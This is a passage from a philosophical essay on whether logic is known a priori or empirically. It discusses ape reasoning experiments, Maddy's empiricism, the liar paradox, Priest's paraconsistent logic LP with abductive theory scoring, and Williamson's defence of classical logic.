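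Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, tested 19 apes of four species. When the experimenter removed the first cup, the apes switched on 60 per cent of trials if it was empty and 69 per cent if it held food, which is only slightly better than choosing at random. One young orangutan did far better when she made both choices herself, switching on 8 per cent of trials after finding nothing and 89 per cent after finding food.

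She might have been following a simple rule of staying with the same pair after a failure and changing pairs after a success. So Jones and Call tested the nine most successful apes again, along with six chimpanzees new to the task, and on some trials put both pieces of food in one pair. The animals responded to where the food went, but on the ordinary trials mixed in with these, they no longer chose differently after seeing an empty cup than after seeing food. The mixture may have confused them. Jones and Call think the task may demand too much of apes to be a good test of their logic.

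Chimpanzees did better on an easier test, described in Jones and Call's *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024). A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, and the experimenter showed it what was in the other. Before seeing inside its own cup, the chimpanzee could swap it for a piece of food half the size of the hidden one. Chimpanzees swapped more often when they had seen food in the other cup, so what they learned about one cup changed what they expected in the other. Simply avoiding empty cups doesn't require this. They may still have been adjusting probabilities, but their behavior looks more like an early form of reasoning with "or" than anything in the original two-cup test.

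### What an inborn rule could justify

Even if infants do reason by disjunctive syllogism, the rule may not be inborn, because a twelve-month-old has spent a year watching things disappear behind other things. But if it is inborn, an infant who infers that the doll is in the cup relies on a rule for which she has never had any evidence. If her inference is still justified, the rule is weakly a priori for her, and the confirmation thesis is false, since she has no scientific theory whose success could support the rule. Maddy can accept this, because she allows that people know rudimentary logic a priori if reliability is enough for knowledge. She is an empiricist because she explains that reliability by what the world is like and how our brains came to fit it.

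In the nineteenth century, Herbert Spencer proposed that what is a priori for the individual comes from the experience of the species. He thought people could inherit habits their ancestors had learned. But natural selection can produce a habit that no ancestor learned. An animal that didn't look behind the second bush after finding no food behind the first would have gone hungry more often and left fewer descendants, whether or not any animal noticed why. So it is hard to see how the infant could inherit her ancestors' evidence, because they may not have had any. She inherits a habit that selection favored because it works.

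Frege would have said that none of this bears on whether the rule is valid, for the same reason that he rejected psychologism. A habit can help an animal survive without being a good rule of inference. "Stay with the same pair of cups after a failure and switch pairs after a success" finds food as long as there is one piece in each pair, but it fails when both pieces are in the same pair. Natural selection tests a habit only in the conditions in which an animal's ancestors lived. If disjunctive syllogism were such a shortcut, it might still feel just as obvious to us.

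Maddy can agree that the origin of a habit doesn't show that the habit is valid, because she doesn't infer validity from origin. She says that disjunctive syllogism works for coins and cups because they are objects with properties, and that we learn this by studying them. She uses evolution only to explain why the rule comes naturally to us.

Maddy's investigation relies on rudimentary logic throughout, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts disjunctive syllogism. She accepts this because she thinks inquiry must start from the methods people already use. Boghossian accepted the same kind of circularity in his argument for modus ponens. The result still has some value, since someone who investigates using a set of rules can find limits to some of them. Maddy began with ordinary classical reasoning and concluded that excluded middle holds only as an idealisation.

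A more serious difficulty is that only part of her account is empirical. We worked out that disjunctive syllogism holds in any world with KF-structure from what "or" and "not" mean there, without examining any coins. We learn from experience only that coins belong to such a world. An apriorist can say that the first is logic and the second is very general physics. Logic would then have something like the distinction between pure and applied geometry, which Boghossian and Wright could not find in it. Maddy can reply that a rule is useless until it applies to something, and that people who believe disjunctive syllogism usually believe it about the world. Both points seem right. If they are, logic has some support that isn't empirical, but we need experience to know where its rules apply.

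Frege would also object that a law of logic should hold for anything we can think about, not only for worlds of a certain kind. But he analysed thoughts into objects and the concepts they fall under. If our minds represent everything that way, disjunctive syllogism will seem to hold everywhere, even if parts of the world don't fit the representation. So when we can't imagine an exception, that may be better evidence about how we think than about how far the rule extends.

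The evolutionary explanation leaves much of classical logic unexplained. It may explain why we look in the second cup when the first is empty, but it is hard to see how anyone's survival could have depended on applying excluded middle to borderline cases of baldness, or on inferring everything from a contradiction. Maddy defends the step from rudimentary to classical logic by arguing that classical logic's idealisations are useful, but someone with other purposes could reasonably prefer different idealisations.

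## Explosion and the liar paradox: choosing a logic by weighing rival theories

Explosion is the classical rule that a contradiction implies every statement. Students who first meet it often think it must be a mistake. For example, nothing seems to follow about the price of fish if it is raining and not raining. The rule usually does no harm, because people rarely think they have found a true contradiction. Priest thinks some contradictions are true, and he concludes that explosion is invalid. His main example is the liar paradox, which the Greeks discussed in the fourth century BC.

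### From the liar to Waterloo

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The paradox also needs a principle about truth: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Applied to L, the principle implies that L is true if and only if L is not true. We can then reason as follows:

1. L is true or L is not true, by excluded middle.
2. If L is true, then by the truth principle it is not true, so it is both.
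3. If L is not true, then by the truth principle it is true, so again it is both.
4. So L is true and L is not true.

Line 4 now leads to anything we like:

5. L is true, from line 4.
6. So L is true or Napoleon won at Waterloo, because "P" implies "P or Q".
7. But L is not true, from line 4.
8. So Napoleon won at Waterloo, by disjunctive syllogism from lines 6 and 7.

The last four lines prove explosion. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis published this proof in 1932, though logicians in twelfth-century Paris already knew it. Anyone who accepts both classical logic and the truth principle therefore has to accept every sentence of their language. Logicians call a theory with this consequence trivial.

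Kripke pointed out in 1975 that ordinary facts can determine whether a sentence is paradoxical. Suppose someone writes "The sentence on the board in Room 12 is not true" on a board, thinking that she is in Room 11. If she is in Room 12, her sentence is paradoxical, and we have to look at the door to find out. But the door only shows us which sentence she is talking about. The reasoning from there to a contradiction is the same as before, and we could construct L without observing anything.

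### Where to stop the argument

Priest accepts line 4 but not line 8. In his logic LP, short for "logic of paradox", a sentence can be true only, false only, or both true and false. We can write these values as 1, 0 and ½. To find the value of a longer sentence, we use rules that, as Hjortland (2019), in *What counts as evidence for a logical theory?*, notes, agree with the classical ones whenever every value is 1 or 0:

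- "Not P" has the value 1 minus the value of P.
- "P and Q" has the lower of the two values.
- "P or Q" has the higher of the two values.

A sentence that is both true and false is still true, so an argument is valid in LP if its conclusion has a value of at least ½ whenever all its premises do. A counterexample to disjunctive syllogism needs a false conclusion, so we can set Q at 0 and try each value of P:

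| P | Q | P or Q | not P | Are both premises at least ½? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The middle row is the liar case, where P is "L is true" and Q is "Napoleon won at Waterloo". Both premises are true and also false, while the conclusion is only false. We normally trust disjunctive syllogism because, if "not P" is true, P can't be what makes "P or Q" true. But when P is both true and false, P can make "P or Q" true even though "not P" is also true.

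LP also loses modus ponens if "if P then Q" has its textbook meaning, "not P, or Q", because the middle row is a counterexample to that rule too. Proof by contradiction fails as well, because a contradiction that follows from an assumption no longer shows that the assumption is only false. Yet every *law* of classical propositional logic survives. For example, the values of "P or not P" and "if P and not P, then Q" never fall below ½. Priest can therefore accept the second law, which corresponds to explosion, and still refuse to infer an arbitrary Q from a contradiction, since that inference would require modus ponens. Carroll's Tortoise also refused to apply modus ponens to premises it had accepted, but Priest has a reason to refuse, since the rule has a counterexample in LP.

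Priest (2024) explains in *Reflections on Williamson on Logic and Validity* that a different "if", for which modus ponens is valid, can be added to LP. But a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942 makes this harder than it looks. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Napoleon won at Waterloo".

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then, by the truth principle, if C is true, Napoleon won at Waterloo.
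3. So Napoleon won at Waterloo, by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2.
4. We got line 3 by supposing that C is true. So if C is true, Napoleon won at Waterloo.
5. Line 4 is just C, so C is true, by the truth principle.
6. So Napoleon won at Waterloo, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 5.

This argument contains no "not" and no contradiction, so accepting contradictions doesn't help. Someone who wants to keep both modus ponens and the truth principle needs an "if" that doesn't allow line 4. The simplest "if" that Priest describes does allow it, so he needs a more complicated one for sentences about truth.

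A second way to escape the liar is to give up excluded middle. Logicians who do this can keep the rules for calculating values but take ½ to mean "neither true nor false", so that only 1 counts as true. L then has the value ½, and line 1 of the original argument isn't true. Kripke and Field developed theories of this kind. Disjunctive syllogism and explosion are valid again, but even "if P then P" is no longer a law when "if" is defined in the textbook way.

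Intuitionists reject excluded middle too, for reasons to do with proof, but this doesn't let them avoid the liar paradox. They accept that deriving a contradiction from P proves "not P". Since supposing that L is true leads to a contradiction, they have to conclude that L is not true, and the truth principle then implies that it is true. Anyone who wants to avoid the paradox by rejecting excluded middle has to give up more of classical logic than intuitionists do.

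Another option, which Williamson prefers, is to keep all of classical logic and restrict the truth principle, so that it applies to "snow is white" but not to L. This makes the word "true" less useful for endorsing statements that people can't repeat. For example, a juror may believe that everything a witness said was true without remembering all of it. With the unrestricted principle, she can infer each statement when someone reads out the transcript, but with a restricted one, she first has to know that none of the statements is an exception.

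### Adding up the scores

Each of these theories gives up something that seemed obvious, so Priest proposes to choose between them by an abductive argument, which supports a theory on the ground that it accounts for the data better overall than its rivals. He lists adequacy to the data, simplicity, consistency, power and the avoidance of ad hoc elements as possible criteria. A theory T gets a score μ between −10 and 10 on each criterion, and each criterion has a weight w for its importance. The theory's overall score is

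ρ(T) = w₁μ₁(T) + w₂μ₂(T) + … + wₙμₙ(T),

and the rational choice is the theory with the highest total.

Here is an example with three criteria. All the numbers are invented:

| | Adequacy | Simplicity | Strength | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| LP | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Classical logic scores lower on adequacy because it forces us to restrict the truth principle. It wins if adequacy has a weight of 0.4, and LP wins if the weight is 0.8. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, the two logics tie when adequacy has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57.

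Priest offers this sum as a reconstruction of what people are arguing about when they praise one logic and criticise another. He doesn't think that anyone actually calculates it. He also mentions a method without scores, in which we rank the theories on each criterion and count the rankings as votes. In the invented example, classical logic would win by two votes to one, however important adequacy is. We could fix this by giving some votes more weight, but then we would need numbers again.

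Priest treats consistency as one criterion among several, so an inconsistent theory can still be the best one overall. Critics often object that someone who accepts contradictions could never lose an argument, because they could accept both their theory and whatever refutes it. Priest replies that accepting both is always possible but usually makes for a bad theory. Suppose a theory implies that a ball is blue, and we can see that it is red. The theory's defender can say that the ball is both, but then has to explain why nobody sees the blue.

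### Williamson's case for classical logic

Williamson uses the same general method and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Semantic Paradoxes and Abductive Methodology* (2017), he argues that revising classical logic has much greater disadvantages than its critics usually recognise. Nearly all scientific theories use "not", "or" and "every", whereas most never use "true", so a weaker logic would prevent scientists from drawing many of the consequences they now draw. Brendel, Ferrari and Mancini, in *Logical Abductivism*, quote his conclusion that restricting logic involves "a vastly greater abductive loss" than restricting the truth principle.

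Williamson (2022), in *Is Logic about Validity?*, argues that logic is about the world, just as physics is. For example, the logical law "Everything is identical with itself" doesn't mention sentences or arguments. A theory's strength here means how informative it is. Einstein's theory of special relativity is much more informative than its denial, which implies only that he went wrong somewhere. Williamson thinks the law of excluded middle is likewise more informative than the claim that it doesn't always hold. He doesn't think a stronger theory is always better, because a trivial theory, which implies everything, is as strong as possible but conflicts with all our evidence.

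Priest objects that every logic determines whether any given argument is valid, so classical logic doesn't answer more questions than its rivals. He adds that an account of evolution is no better for implying that there are more species. In *Reflections on Priest's Reflections*, Williamson (2024) replies that Priest has confused a logic with a description of it. For example, in the weakest logic Williamson considers in his earlier chapter, premises imply only themselves. We can describe this logic completely in a sentence, but a scientist who used it could never draw a new conclusion.

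Basic LP has the same laws as classical logic. It is weaker only in what follows from premises that aren't laws, and those inferences matter most to physicists. So Williamson's argument from science counts against LP more clearly than any comparison of laws does.

Some rival logics aren't weaker than classical logic. Connexive logics contain a law, named after the late Roman philosopher Boethius, on which "if P then Q" rules out "if P then not Q". This sounds right, since nobody would say both "if it rains, the match is off" and "if it rains, the match isn't off". On the textbook reading of "if", both are true whenever it doesn't rain. Williamson answers that the law conflicts with a more obvious principle, that "Q and not Q" implies "Q" and also implies "not Q". He thinks that the law attracts us because we judge an "if" statement by supposing the first half and then asking about the second,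 and that this habit sometimes leads to contradictions.

Classical logic is simpler than LP in that it has two truth values rather than three, but Hjortland points out that non-classical logics often have fewer rules of proof, which is also a kind of simplicity. He thinks we shouldn't give simplicity much weight. Classical mechanics is simpler than quantum mechanics, but physicists gave it up as a general theory because it couldn't explain enough.

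### Keeping only the instances that science needs

Hjortland's main reply to Williamson is that science can manage without unrestricted classical rules. Mathematicians use excluded middle and proof by contradiction to prove things about numbers, sets and functions. A logician who rejects "for every P, P or not P" can still accept "for every mathematical P, P or not P". In Kripke's and Field's theories of truth, every sentence of arithmetic has the value 1 or 0, so classical reasoning about arithmetic is safe. Hjortland therefore rejects the argument that science needs mathematics, mathematics needs classical logic, and so science needs classical logic. He grants that the restricted rules may be less simple and claims only that science could manage with them.

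Priest makes a similar proposal for LP. For a subject assumed to contain no contradictions, he adds explosion as a rule for that subject only, which lets us reason about it as classical logicians do. Anyone who then found a contradiction there would have to accept everything. Adding only the statement that the subject contains no contradictions would not help, because when P is both true and false, "not (P and not P)" has the value ½ and so counts as true.

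Priest concludes from this that LP is, in a clear sense, the *stronger* logic, since it can handle every situation classical logic can handle and some others. Williamson answers that we could make any physical theory stronger in this sense by deleting one of its laws, since physicists could put the law back when they needed it. That seems a decisive objection to the claim about strength. Williamson also thinks the added rule is ad hoc, because Priest's only test for whether a subject is consistent is whether the rule is safe there. And Priest can't use the rule for everything in mathematics, since he thinks some of the paradoxes about sets are true contradictions.

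Applied mathematics is a further problem for restricted laws. Williamson argues that accepting the instances of the classical laws that scientists need often undermines our reason for giving up the general laws. Suppose a woman rejects excluded middle because of borderline cases of baldness, and wants to count the bald men in a room of twenty. If seven are bald, subtraction seems to show that the other thirteen are not. But she can't assume that each man either is bald or isn't, so she can't conclude this, even though she accepts all of arithmetic.

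The objection has less force against someone who changes her logic only because of the liar paradox. Physicists' statements about rods and electrons don't contain the word "true", so she can accept the classical rules for all of them. Her theory then does very little harm to science, and the same is true of Williamson's. She restricts the classical rules so that the principle about truth can hold without exception, and he does the reverse. We can't use the success of physics to decide which of them is right.

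### Intuitions, proofs and observations

Much of this dispute depends on what the data are. Priest takes them to be people's intuitions about whether particular arguments in ordinary language are valid. He doesn't much trust intuitions about general patterns, because people often haven't considered enough examples. For instance, most of us would accept that "if P then R" implies "if P and Q, then R". But "if we go to the station, we can get to London by train" doesn't seem to imply "if we go to the station and there is a strike, we can get to London by train".

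Even modus ponens looks less secure when we apply it many times in a row. Eliza is a child on day 1, and if she is a child on one day, she is a child on the next. After 99,999 uses of modus ponens, we can conclude that she is a child on day 100,000, when she would be more than 270 years old. Priest says only that we should be less sure of the general pattern than of its ordinary instances, and doesn't claim that the example refutes modus ponens.

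Hjortland doubts this kind of evidence for several reasons. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. Intuitions are also least stable about the rules that logicians dispute, such as explosion, and in this case they conflict. Most people accept both the step from "P" to "P or Q" and disjunctive syllogism, but object to explosion when they see that it follows. At least one of these intuitions is wrong, or else we can't always chain valid steps together. Bîgu (2026) argues in *Anti-excepționalismul logic* that logical intuitions lack the objective consensus that scientists have about empirical data.

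Mathematical practice is a more stable source of data, and Hjortland agrees that it favours classical logic. Williamson thinks that mathematicians have used proof by cases, disjunctive syllogism and excluded middle for thousands of years, long before anyone wrote down a system of classical logic. Priest answers that they haven't always reasoned classically. For example, mathematicians in the eighteenth century found the slope of the curve y = x² by considering a tiny change in x, which they called dx:

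((x + dx)² − x²)/dx = (2x·dx + dx²)/dx = 2x + dx = 2x.

Early users of calculus treated dx as nonzero when they divided by it, then as zero when they dropped it. They reasoned from contradictory assumptions but did not infer every statement from them. Williamson thinks they probably avoided the awkward questions and hoped that somebody would answer them later. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians removed the contradiction by defining slopes in terms of limits, which suggests that they had regarded it as a defect.

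Quine's followers would want observation to count as well. Hjortland describes how we might test disjunctive syllogism. We take a well-supported theory that implies both "P or Q" and "not P", and see whether we can confirm or refute Q. If the evidence is strongly against Q, we have to give something up, and it could be the rule. This kind of test faces the difficulty of relying on the rule being tested, but for disjunctive syllogism we can avoid that by stating the rule as an axiom.

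But explosion can't be tested this way if contradictions are never true, because we could never find a case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Hjortland adds that some logicians reject explosion even though they think it never leads from truth to falsehood. They believe that the premises of a valid argument must also be relevant to its conclusion. They expect the same observations as classical logicians, so no observation could settle that disagreement.

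Priest thinks there are true contradictions outside language too. Brendel and colleagues report his view that a thing may be in a contradictory state at the instant its motion changes. If so, we could test explosion empirically. But it is hard to see what would count as observing such a state. A film of a car pulling away shows where the car is at each moment, and people who accept true contradictions can agree with people who reject them about everything the film shows.

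In practice, logicians discuss paradoxes more than either of these kinds of evidence. Current anti-exceptionalists think that logicians choose theories much as scientists do. Martin and Hjortland say in *Evidence in logic* that attention to paradoxes is probably the main difference between these anti-exceptionalists and Quine. The liar paradox is a problem for every theory of truth and logic, and nobody discovered it by experiment.

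### Logics that make predictions

Martin and Hjortland have also proposed that logicians judge theories mainly by their predictions, a view they call logical predictivism. *Disentangling scientific realism from anti-exceptionalism* (Arenhart, Arroyo and Melo, 2025) describes this view as an answer to problems with abductive choice. It is often easy to adjust a theory to fit data we already have, so a successful prediction about a case we haven't yet considered is more impressive.

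The textbook account of "if" implies that an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is. So it predicts that "if there are no planets anywhere, the solar system has at least eight planets" is true, but English speakers reject that sentence. A defender can say that the sentence is true but misleading, or that English "if" is a different word from the one in the textbook. We need a rule for translating English into the theory's symbols to get any prediction about English, and we can always blame the translation when a prediction fails. So Quine's point about failed predictions applies to logic too.

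Predictions about mathematics turn out better. Someone who noticed disjunctive syllogism in a few proofs could correctly predict that mathematicians will accept it in others. But her success supports the rule only if mathematicians are reliable about validity. Martin makes a related assumption about logicians in *Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic and the Burden of Explanation*. He argues that, because they are experts, what they do is the best guide to what counts as good evidence in their field.

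He also objects that other anti-exceptionalists rarely explain what it means for a logic to fit data or be simple, and that they often describe how logicians *could* choose theories without showing that they do choose them this way. Logicians don't measure constants or use statistics to test their theories, so their methods must resemble those of science in other ways. These are fair criticisms, but studying logicians' practice doesn't establish whether their methods tend to lead to the truth. Priest doesn't establish this either, and he admits that he hasn't explained why a simpler logic should be more likely to be true. He thinks the same problem arises for theories in every field.

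### Which logic to compare logics with

To score a theory, we have to work out what follows from it, and Stewart Shapiro asked which logic we should use for that. Martin and Hjortland call this the background logic problem. If our argument for a logic is valid in that logic, we seem to have begged the question against logicians who reject one of its steps. If the argument is invalid in that logic, we have undermined our own reasons for choosing it.

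Priest answers that we should use the logic we already have. We only need to add, multiply and find the largest of a few numbers, and to draw some fairly simple consequences, so most logics should give the same result. If we change our logic, we should repeat the calculation in the new one. In the worst case, each of two logics would score higher when we used the other, and we would switch back and forth forever. Priest knows of no such case, and he thinks one would show that something was wrong with both theories and that we should look for a third.

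Martin and Hjortland worry that people who start with different logics might never agree, even with all the same evidence. Priest thinks nobody's starting point can be too far wrong, because an animal that reasoned "if nothing can see me, I am safe; I can't see anything; so I am safe" wouldn't live long. Like Maddy's account of disjunctive syllogism, this argument helps with rules that matter to survival, but classical logic and LP differ mainly over contradictions, which no animal has to deal with.

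Martin and Hjortland report that Woods, in *Logical Partisanhood*, proposes that we should switch from one logic to another only if all the theories under consideration support the same choice. This would prevent endless switching, but it would also make change very hard, because the logic we already use would have to support its own replacement.

A different answer is to use only rules that all sides accept. Every rule of LP is valid in classical logic, so the rules these two share are just the rules of LP. But those may not be enough even for the final step of the comparison. Suppose we know that the best theory is either classical logic or LP, and we find that it isn't classical logic. We would conclude that it is LP by disjunctive syllogism, which is invalid in LP. Priest can say that his scores are consistent, so the rule is safe here. He may well be right, but he would be relying on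 a rule that he, unlike the other side, accepts only with restrictions. If we include more than two logics, there may be no shared rules at all, because, as Martin and Hjortland report, Priest has argued that no rule is valid in all of them.

The truth table given earlier shows that disjunctive syllogism is invalid in LP, but only if a sentence with the value 0 doesn't also have the value ½. We took this for granted, as classical logicians would. Williamson criticised defenders of many-valued logics for relying on classical logic in this way in their metalogic, which is reasoning about what follows from what in a logic. Priest agrees that a paraconsistent logician should use her own logic to state the meanings of the logical words, since otherwise people could accuse her of incoherence. A logician who restricts classical rules only for sentences about truth can answer more easily that three-valued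 tables are ordinary mathematics, where she accepts classical reasoning. Priest can't say this so easily, because he thinks there are contradictions in set theory, the usual framework for metalogic.

### Who sets the weights

If people disagree about how much a criterion should count, Priest suggests that they apply the same method to that question, leaving out the disputed criterion. They would still need weights for the other criteria. He accepts this because he thinks all inquiry starts from beliefs and standards that people already have. But two people who start with different weights may each confirm the weights they started with.

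Brendel and colleagues think that Priest and Williamson disagree mainly about what a logic has to explain, since they use similar criteria and may even weight them similarly. Priest is trying to account for validity in ordinary language, where people talk about truth all the time, so he sees a restricted truth principle as a serious failure. Williamson is looking for the most general laws about the world, so he sees the liar as only a problem about a word. In the invented example, Williamson could raise the adequacy score of classical logic from 5 to 8, although the formula doesn't determine whether he is entitled to do so. Classical logic would then win with both sets of weights, by 8.6 to 6.2 and by 8.2 to 7.4.

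So the method can't be used to choose neutrally between them, although Brendel and colleagues think it still helps to show what they disagree about. Erickson, in *More Limits of Abductivism About Logic*, is more pessimistic. She argues that our prior conception of logic influences which theories and virtues we consider, and that abductive choice therefore fails to pick out the best logic. She recommends revising logic piece by piece, which requires no neutral starting point. For the liar, this would mean asking what to do about a particular step in the argument without first ranking whole logics, which is closer to how logicians usually discuss the paradox.

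Bîgu also objects that logic is normative and physics isn't. If an argument is valid, we seem to have a duty not to accept its premises while rejecting its conclusion. Hjortland would reply that a logical theory only describes which arguments are valid, and that we need a separate theory of what we should believe. Two people can agree that a set of beliefs is inconsistent and still disagree about whether it is reasonable to hold them all. For example, an author might believe each sentence of her book but be sure that it contains a mistake somewhere.

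### Abductive choice without observation

Priest's formula doesn't require data from the senses, so an apriorist can use it. She can count intuitions about validity as a priori evidence, derive the liar paradox by reasoning alone, and prefer the theory that deals with it most simply. Priest allows that logical truths may turn out to be analytic, and Williamson thinks logic can remain mainly an "armchair" subject.

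An empiricist can reply that strength matters partly because scientists need strong logics, and that we know only from experience how successful their theories are. This is true, so observation plays some part in the score. But it is hard to see how different observations would have changed the score. If light rays had obeyed Euclid's geometry and electrons had behaved like billiard balls, physicists would still have needed "not", "or" and "every", and the liar paradox would have been just as puzzling.

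### One correct logic or several

Priest denies that the formula rules out pluralism, the view that there is more than one correct logic, even though it seems to select a single best theory. We can use the same method to choose a logic for each subject, and then to decide whether a theory with several logics is better than a theory with one. A pluralist can match each logic closely to its subject, which improves the fit with the data. But her theory is less unified, and Priest compares her to an astronomer with a different theory of motion for every planet.

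Hjortland thinks abductive choice might support local pluralism, on which different logics suit different subjects, but he sees problems for global pluralism. For example, a local pluralist might use classical logic for numbers and LP for sentences about truth. This faces the same problem with mixed arguments as a separate logic for particles, since some sentences, such as "every theorem of arithmetic is true", are about both numbers and truth.

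Two logics could also get the same score. Priest mentions a range of logics between intuitionistic and classical logic, some of which may score about equally well. He thinks it may then be rational to pick any of these or to suspend judgement, but neither option implies that they are all correct.

Arenhart and colleagues argue that most anti-exceptionalists have assumed scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true, including what they imply about things we can't observe. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of that view, thinks we should believe only that a good theory fits what we can observe. Physicists can use quantum mechanics without deciding between interpretations that make the same predictions. If several logics account equally well for the arguments people accept, we could likewise learn from each how validity might work without believing that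 any of them is the true one. A mathematician with this attitude would keep using disjunctive syllogism in her proofs but have no opinion about whether explosion is valid.
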